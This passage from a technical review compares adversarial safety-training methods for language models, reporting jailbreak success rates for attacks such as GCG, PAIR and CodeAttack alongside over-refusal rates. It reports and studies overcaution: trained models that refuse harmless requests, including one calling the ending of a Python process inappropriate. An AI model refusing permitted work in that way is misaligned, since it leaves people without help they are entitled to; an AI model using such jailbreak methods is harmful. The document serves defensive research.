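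After an eight-token opening, the ASD version of Qwen still refused explicitly in a substantial share of cases. ASD lost its advantage on Llama-3, where the ASD and DAT versions both complied 9% of the time and DAT refused explicitly more often (16% versus 6%).

ASD was more robust than DAT in the standard tests on JailbreakBench, again in per cent:

| Model | Training | PAIR | Sampled prompts | Any attack | Over-refusal | MMLU |
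|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 92 | 98 | 100 | 16.0 | 78.9 |
| | DAT | 35 | 11 | 44 | 50.0 | 77.3 |
| | ASD | 3 | 11 | 14 | 68.8 | 78.2 |
| | DAT, then ASD | 0 | 1 | 1 | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 70 | 99 | 100 | 20.0 | 63.8 |
| | DAT | 38 | 15 | 47 | 57.6 | 63.1 |
| | ASD | 0 | 0 | 8 | 56.0 | 63.3 |

Most of the difference comes from PAIR, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues used a stronger version of it than Hu and colleagues did. ASD also trains on the attacks used in the test (PAIR, GCG, Best-of-N, AutoDAN and sampled prompts), while DAT trains only on sampled prompts and embedding attacks. ASD's better results could therefore come from the wider range of training attacks as much as from the new loss.

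That range takes a lot of compute, because ASD runs a new search for text attacks before every round of training, with about 228,000 attempts each time. Qwen went through five rounds and Llama-3 through seven, so ASD is not a low-cost method in the sense that CAT is.

MMLU stayed within a point of the original on both models, but Qwen's over-refusal rose from 16.0% to 68.8%. It refused 68% of harmless prompts containing a word with a second, dangerous meaning, compared with 8% for the original and 20% for DAT. Nearly all of its refusals were indirect. In one, it called ending a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing it. Over-refusal is much worse without the loss on ordinary prompts. After a single round on Llama-3, the model refused 24.4% of the XSTest prompts with that loss and all of them without it.

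## Training budget, over-refusal and answer quality

Attacks that need little compute make longer adversarial training practical, so it matters how longer training affects a model's answers to harmless requests. Few studies vary the training budget and also measure over-refusal. The closest ones change the number of updates, the strength of the attack or the choice of prompts, and their results don't show that refusals always increase with more training. Over-refusal can become very high within about a hundred updates, but in one R2D2 run it then fell as training continued.

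### Five checkpoints of one R2D2 run

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, fine-tuned the base version of Mistral-7B in two runs of 500 updates each. One used only ordinary conversations. The other added R2D2's toward and away losses and a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each update, GCG took five steps on eight of these prompts, so each prompt got a fresh attack about every 22 updates.

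To compare checkpoints, the researchers generated one set of GCG attacks and tried it on all of them. They also ran new GCG attacks against three of the R2D2 checkpoints. Three people rated the answers to 60 harmless prompts without knowing which checkpoint had written them. The figures are percentages:

| Training | Updates | Stored GCG attacks | New GCG attacks | XSTest refusals | Fully helpful | At least partly helpful |
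|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 30 | 0.0 | – | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R2D2 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R2D2 | 100 | 0.0 | – | 100 | – | – |
| R2D2 | 250 | 3.5 | 41.5 | 66.4 | 15.0 | 63.3 |
| R2D2 | 500 | 25.0 | 61.3 | 22.8 | 25.0 | 86.7 |
| Ordinary | 500 | 57.8 | – | 7.6 | 21.7 | 100 |

For the first 100 updates, the R2D2 model resisted every attack, but it also refused every XSTest prompt, so its resistance was worthless. Over-refusal then fell, and the attacks began to work again. The stored attacks greatly understate the decline in robustness. At update 500, they succeeded 25.0% of the time, while new attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time. Lan and colleagues ran no new attacks on the ordinary model, so it is unclear how much protection R2D2 still gave at that point.

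The loss functions may explain this pattern. In this version of R2D2, the away loss ignores any token of the harmful answer whose probability is below about 0.7%, and the toward loss is close to zero once the model reliably refuses. A model that refuses everything therefore gets almost no gradient from either, but its loss on ordinary conversations is still high, so most of the remaining updates would teach it to answer. Fresh attacks should push the adversarial losses back up, but five GCG steps every 22 updates may be too few. CAT's attacks take little enough compute to run on every harmful prompt at each update, which might prevent this loss of robustness, though nobody seems to have tracked a CAT run in the same way.

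At the end of both runs, answer quality was about the same, with 15 fully helpful answers from the R2D2 model and 13 from the ordinarily fine-tuned model. However, the R2D2 model still refused 8 of the 60 prompts, while the other model refused none. R2D2 took 187 GPU-hours, compared with 2.2 for ordinary fine-tuning, even though it ran on faster GPUs.

These results come from a single run, which started from a base model that had to learn conversation and refusal at the same time. A finished chat model might not go through a phase of refusing everything. The learning rate also fell over the 500 updates, so stopping at update 100 isn't the same as planning a run of 100 updates.

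### What extra training compute buys

An attacker can also use more compute. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) compares compute used for attacks with compute used for adversarial training, on models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Six of its seven tasks are classification tasks, such as recognising spam. In the seventh, chat models respond to harmful questions.

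For the spam task, they plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the compute spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If A is the attack compute, D the training compute and s the slope, then roughly

$$A=k\,D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

where k depends on the model. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the training compute would make the attack only 1.4 times as expensive. An attacker who also doubled their compute would come out ahead.

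Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each example took more to process. They also had a higher k. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could eventually require more compute than defence if this trend continues in much larger models.

Replacing the training attack with one that needs less compute would raise k without changing s, provided the model learned as much from each example. With s = 0.5, a hundredfold saving would mean that an attacker needed ten times as much compute for the same training budget. Language models often don't learn as much from such attacks, since training on embedding attacks protects poorly against rewritten requests. These results also don't measure over-refusal, because a spam classifier can't refuse requests.

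### Stronger attacks for the same compute

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, varied the strength of an attack that needs hardly any computation. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does, but at random layers and tokens:

$$h'_{l,t}=h_{l,t}-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h_{l,t}$$

Q_l sets whether removal applies to layer l at all, and M_{l,t} sets whether it applies to token t in that layer. Each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so removal affects an average of p² of all layer-token pairs, or a quarter at p = 0.5. DeepRefusal also places the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before some refusals, which teaches the model to stop after it has begun to comply.

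The training data contained 2,000 harmful prompts, 4,000 ordinary ones and 500 harmless but risky-sounding ones from XSTest and OR-Bench. One epoch took about 45 minutes on a single A100. Over-refusal is the share of 200 other XSTest and OR-Bench prompts that the model refused. CodeAttack hides the harmful request in a programming task. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent:

| p | GCG | CodeAttack | Direction removed | Over-refusal |
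|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 46.7 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 14.0 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 0.8 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Raising p from 0 to 0.5 cut GCG's success rate by 48 points and raised over-refusal by 8.5 points. On 200 prompts, that increase in over-refusal is only just larger than chance would explain. Raising p from 0.5 to 1 added 21 points of over-refusal and had almost no effect on robustness, because these attacks were already failing. A developer who chose p by attack success alone could easily set it too high.

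The MMLU scores at p = 0 and p = 0.5 were nearly the same (63.8% and 63.6%), but the MT-Bench score fell from 6.28 to 5.94 out of 10. The original model had scored 6.89 on MT-Bench. Xie and colleagues don't give quality scores for higher values of p.

They also disagree with ReFAT about recalculating the refusal direction during training. When they tried it, the direction was unstable, and attacks that removed it from the trained model succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% when the direction was computed once before training. If this holds more widely, even ReFAT's small amount of extra computation is unnecessary. The two methods differ in where they remove the direction and how they choose it, which may explain the disagreement.

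### Hard prompts and harmless look-alikes

The choice of prompts can matter more than the length of training or the strength of the attack. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) started with 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 answers to each from the model they wanted to train. They kept the prompts for which some but not all of the answers were harmful, then trained the model to give one of its own safe answers to each. The prompts stay fixed during training, so this isn't strictly adversarial training, but it isolates the effect of the data.

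Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on the half of the prompts that had most often drawn harmful answers, or on a random half. In two further runs, they alternated these prompts with harmless ones that look like jailbreaks, with role-play or hypothetical framing, and paired them with helpful answers. A control run used only plain harmless prompts. The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak and refusals of two kinds of harmless prompts, in per cent:

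| Training prompts | Attack success: 8B / 3B | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused: 8B / 3B | Plain harmless prompts refused: 8B / 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5 / 20.1 | 22.4 / 14.3 | 4.5 / 5.1 |
| Plain harmless | 12.8 / 11.8 | 32.4 / 17.6 | 4.7 / 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 / 1.1 | 83.8 / 90.0 | 32.0 / 55.1 |
| Random half | 3.1 / 0.9 | 78.6 / 91.4 | 35.7 / 43.5 |
| Hardest half + look-alikes | 5.1 / 3.4 | 49.0 / 66.2 | 14.3 / 19.0 |
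| Random half + look-alikes | 7.9 / 6.8 | 30.0 / 52.4 | 16.7 / 13.7 |

Without the look-alikes, both models learned to refuse nearly anything that resembled a jailbreak. Only about 120 updates (1,194 prompts in batches of ten) raised the 8B model's refusal rate on harmless jailbreak-like prompts from 22.4% to 83.8%. The control run raised this rate by only 10 points, so the harmful prompts caused most of the increase.

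Adding look-alikes doubled the number of updates but sharply reduced over-refusal. Compared with training the 8B model on the random half alone, adding look-alikes cut refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts by 48.6 points and raised attack success by 4.8 points. The look-alikes also came from WildJailbreak, so the model might have learned that collection's style. But refusals of similar harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, another collection, fell from 74.3% to 39.8%, so at least part of the benefit carries over.

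Some of the protection did disappear. On harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, attacks succeeded against the original 8B model 3.2% of the time. With look-alikes mixed in, the rate was 2.9% for the hardest half and 4.4% for the random half. Gupta and colleagues describe all the mixed models as well below the original on every safety test, which is wrong for this test. The control run of the same length, which had a rate of 5.0%, may be a fairer comparison.

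When the training data included look-alikes, training on the hardest prompts gave about 3 points lower attack success on WildJailbreak than training on random ones, but 14 to 19 points more refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts. Finding the hardest prompts also takes a lot of computation, since sampling 64 answers to each of 5,000 prompts means generating 320,000 answers to choose 1,194 training examples. A developer who skipped the ranking could sample fewer answers per prompt, though the random half also came from the filtered pool.

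Gupta and colleagues measured no general answer quality, so it is unclear whether the models got worse at tasks they still agreed to do.

### Over-refusal across defences

Xie and colleagues compared DeepRefusal with several other defences on the same 200 harmless prompts. Circuit breakers are a fine-tuning method that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers instead of teaching the model to refuse, so a model that starts to comply often ends up producing gibberish. "Harmful openings" means refusal training in which some refusals follow the start of a harmful answer. The figures are over-refusal rates in per cent:

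| Training | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 39.5 | 51.0 | 33.0 | 20.0 |
| Refusal training + harmful openings | 20.0 | 43.0 | 36.0 | 28.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 29.0 | 21.5 | 8.5 | 30.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 16.5 |
| LAT | 28.5 | – | – | – |
| CAT | – | 17.5 | – | – |

Only the first three rows share the same training data. Xie and colleagues did not match the data or the training budget for circuit breakers, LAT and CAT, so these figures describe particular trained models and can't show which method causes less over-refusal for a given training budget. The table also omits the original models, so it doesn't show how much over-refusal each defence added.

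The ranking of methods by over-refusal rate varies by model. DeepRefusal had the lowest rate on Mistral and the highest on Gemma. Plain refusal training had the highest rate on both Llama models but gave little protection. On Llama-3, this training raised GCG's success rate from 24% to 62%, while LAT lowered it to 2% with fewer refusals of harmless prompts.

Xie and colleagues think circuit breakers do well on over-refusal because they partly abandon refusal. That may be right, but their judge counts gibberish as a refusal, so gibberish responses to harmless prompts would have raised the over-refusal rate. Circuit breakers also left some gaps in protection, such as CodeAttack, which succeeded 45.7% of the time against them on Llama-3 and 0.2% against DeepRefusal.

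The methods rank differently again on answer quality. On Llama-3, circuit breakers lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.10, LAT by 0.37, refusal training by 0.62 and DeepRefusal by 0.95. But DeepRefusal lowered the MMLU score by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for LAT. LAT also lowered the GSM8K mathematics score from 75.4% to 60.4%.

The published scores for circuit breakers on Llama-3, 42.84% on GSM8K and 58.82% on MMLU, are identical to those for circuit breakers on Mistral. One pair is probably a copying error, more likely the Llama-3 pair, because the scores are close to those of the original Mistral model. Taken at face value, the GSM8K score suggests that circuit breakers damaged Llama-3's mathematics even more, but the claim that they harm mathematical ability needs new evidence.

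### Matching the original model's outputs

Training can also limit over-refusal by keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested this on models that were learning new tasks, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German summaries and science questions, one task after another, and mixed the same 500 safety examples into each stage. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were jailbreak-like harmless requests with helpful answers. (They call this "replay", but it is unrelated to minibatch replay.)

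The loss had three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,L_{\text{answers}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{match}}$$

L_answers trains the model to reproduce the supplied refusals and helpful answers. L_match compares the model's raw scores for every possible next token with those the original model gave on the same safety examples. The researchers stored the original scores in advance, so matching doesn't require running a second model. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 separates the effects of the two losses.

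The table gives averages over three orders of the tasks, in per cent. The harmful requests came from HarmBench without any attack, and the last column uses an especially difficult part of OR-Bench:

| Model | Safety loss | Harmful answers | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| | None | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| | Supplied answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
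| | Matching | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| | Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original model | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| | None | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| | Supplied answers | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| | Matching | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| | Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

The three runs with a safety loss used the same examples and the same number of updates, but their OR-Bench refusal rates on Mistral ranged from 18.1% to 66.4%. The choice of objective therefore made a large difference to over-refusal at a fixed training budget.

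Matching preserves the original model's behavior, including its faults. This worked well for Llama on XSTest, where the original refused few prompts and rarely gave harmful answers. But Mistral kept most of its harmful answers, and Llama kept refusing about three quarters of the OR-Bench prompts. Using both losses worked well on Llama, with 1.4% harmful answers and less than half as many XSTest refusals as training on supplied answers alone. On Mistral, it reduced over-refusal slightly but also weakened protection somewhat.

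Balancing the safety examples also reduced over-refusal. When Mistral was trained with both losses on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, instead of 350 harmful and 150 harmless, its refusal rate on OR-Bench fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, but its rate of harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 points. This comparison covered only two task orders.

Scores on the three tasks barely changed. Mistral's programming score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with every safety loss and without one, even as over-refusal changed by more than 60 points. The models could still learn the tasks, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't test open-ended conversation, so it's unclear whether the models were still good assistants. The researchers also didn't test jailbreaks, so matching may behave differently when someone attacks the model.

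A similar loss on ordinary prompts kept ASD from refusing every harmless request. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that this loss mattered just as much in ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, where removing it cut the share of harmless prompts that the model answered from 40.4% to 1.2%. Even 40.4% is low, so keeping the model's answers to ordinary prompts stable evidently prevents it from refusing almost everything but does not stop it from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado matched their model to the original on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks as well as on ordinary ones, which may be why matching caused so little over-refusal.

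### Why the trade-off appears within models but not across them

In most of these experiments, changes that reduced a model's harmful answers also increased its refusals of harmless prompts. Yet across the 21 finished models that Al Hasan and Biswas audited, the two rates were almost uncorrelated. Even if the true correlation were zero, each model could still have a strong trade-off between them.

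A simple model from signal detection theory shows how. Suppose a language model gives each prompt a score for how harmful it seems, and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold t. The scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0, those of harmful prompts one with mean d, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Then

$$\text{over-refusal}=1-\Phi(t),\qquad \text{harmful compliance}=\Phi(t-d)$$

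where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The separation d measures how well the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

With separation d = 3 and threshold t = 1.5, the rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal are both 6.7%. If training lowers the threshold to 0.5, harmful compliance falls to 0.6% but over-refusal rises to 30.9%, which is the trade-off within one model. Across models, the two rates can rise and fall together. Both are 15.9% for a worse model with d = 2 and t = 1, and both are 2.3% for a better model with d = 4 and t = 2. In a collection of models that differ in both threshold and separation, the correlation between the two rates can easily be near zero.

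The models in the audit differ in both threshold and separation. On OR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts and complied with 29.71% of harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% and complied with 0.30%. Solving the two equations for the separation, d, gives 3.3 for DeepSeek and 4.0 for Llama, so much of the contrast comes from their thresholds. Qwen-2.5-7B had both rates below 1% and has a separation of 5.4. Airavata-7B did badly on both and has a separation of 1.4.

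The same formula can indicate whether training taught a model to recognise harm better or only to refuse more readily:

$$d=\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{harmful compliance})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{over-refusal})$$

The next table applies it to the published rates. Separations are comparable only within a study, because the prompts and attacks differ:

| Study | Model | Training | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Mistral-7B | R2D2, 250 updates | 1.4 |
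| | | R2D2, 500 updates | 1.4 |
| | | Ordinary, 500 updates | 1.2 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Original model | 2.0 |
| | | Hardest half | 1.0 |
| | | Hardest half + look-alikes | 1.7 |
| | | Random half + look-alikes | 1.9 |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | DeepRefusal, p = 0 | 0.8 |
| | | DeepRefusal, p = 0.5 | 2.6 |
| | | DeepRefusal, p = 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Mistral-7B | Original model | 1.6 |
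| | | Supplied answers | 2.9 |
| | Llama-3-8B | Original model | 3.2 |
| | | Supplied answers | 2.9 |
| | | Both losses | 3.5 |

These values use the stored GCG attacks for Lan and colleagues, WildJailbreak for Gupta and colleagues, GCG for Xie and colleagues, and XSTest with plain harmful requests for Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. They are rough because real scores may not follow normal distributions, and because a model can give a safe answer to a harmful request without refusing it, which makes the separation look larger.

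R2D2's separation was the same at 250 and 500 updates, so the second half of training seems mainly to have moved the refusal threshold. Separation was far lower against new attacks, at about −0.2 after 250 updates and 0.5 after 500. The negative value means that, at 250 updates, the model refused harmless XSTest prompts slightly more often than it resisted these attacks.

Training on hard prompts alone halved Llama's separation, and adding the look-alikes restored it almost to its original level. So these models were safer than the original only because they refused more readily, and a developer might have got a similar result by making the original model refuse more often.

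DeepRefusal shows that the trade-off can change. Separation more than tripled as p rose from 0 to 0.5, and it was only beyond 0.5 that stronger training mostly added refusals. Training on supplied answers also nearly doubled Mistral's separation, probably because the original model's weak safety training left much room for improvement. Llama already distinguished the two kinds of prompts fairly well, and the same examples made it slightly worse at this unless the loss also kept it close to the original model.

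Lan and colleagues examined the trade-off inside the R2D2 model by removing directions linked to refusal at a single layer. At update 500, removing three directions cut the success rate of the stored attacks from 25.0% to zero but raised XSTest refusals from 22.8% to 96.8%. Removing only one direction cut attack success almost as much, to 0.3%, and raised XSTest refusals to just 36.4%. The model's responses to harmful and harmless prompts evidently share some internal mechanisms, but they can change by different amounts. The stored attacks also came from an unaltered model, so some may have failed only because the intervention changed the model.

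At update 50, removing three directions lowered XSTest refusals from 100% to zero, but every answer in the helpfulness test was empty or nonsensical.

Defences that avoid over-refusal may also be easier to remove from models whose weights are public. *HARC* (2026) proposes a defence that changes only a few directions in the activations, which helps it preserve the model's abilities and avoid needless refusals. Fine-tuning the defended Llama-3.1-8B on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo the protection. Circuit breakers, which change more of the activations, still protected the model partially until about 400 examples. Fine-tuning never undid a third defence, RepBend, in this test, but only because the model refused nearly every request.
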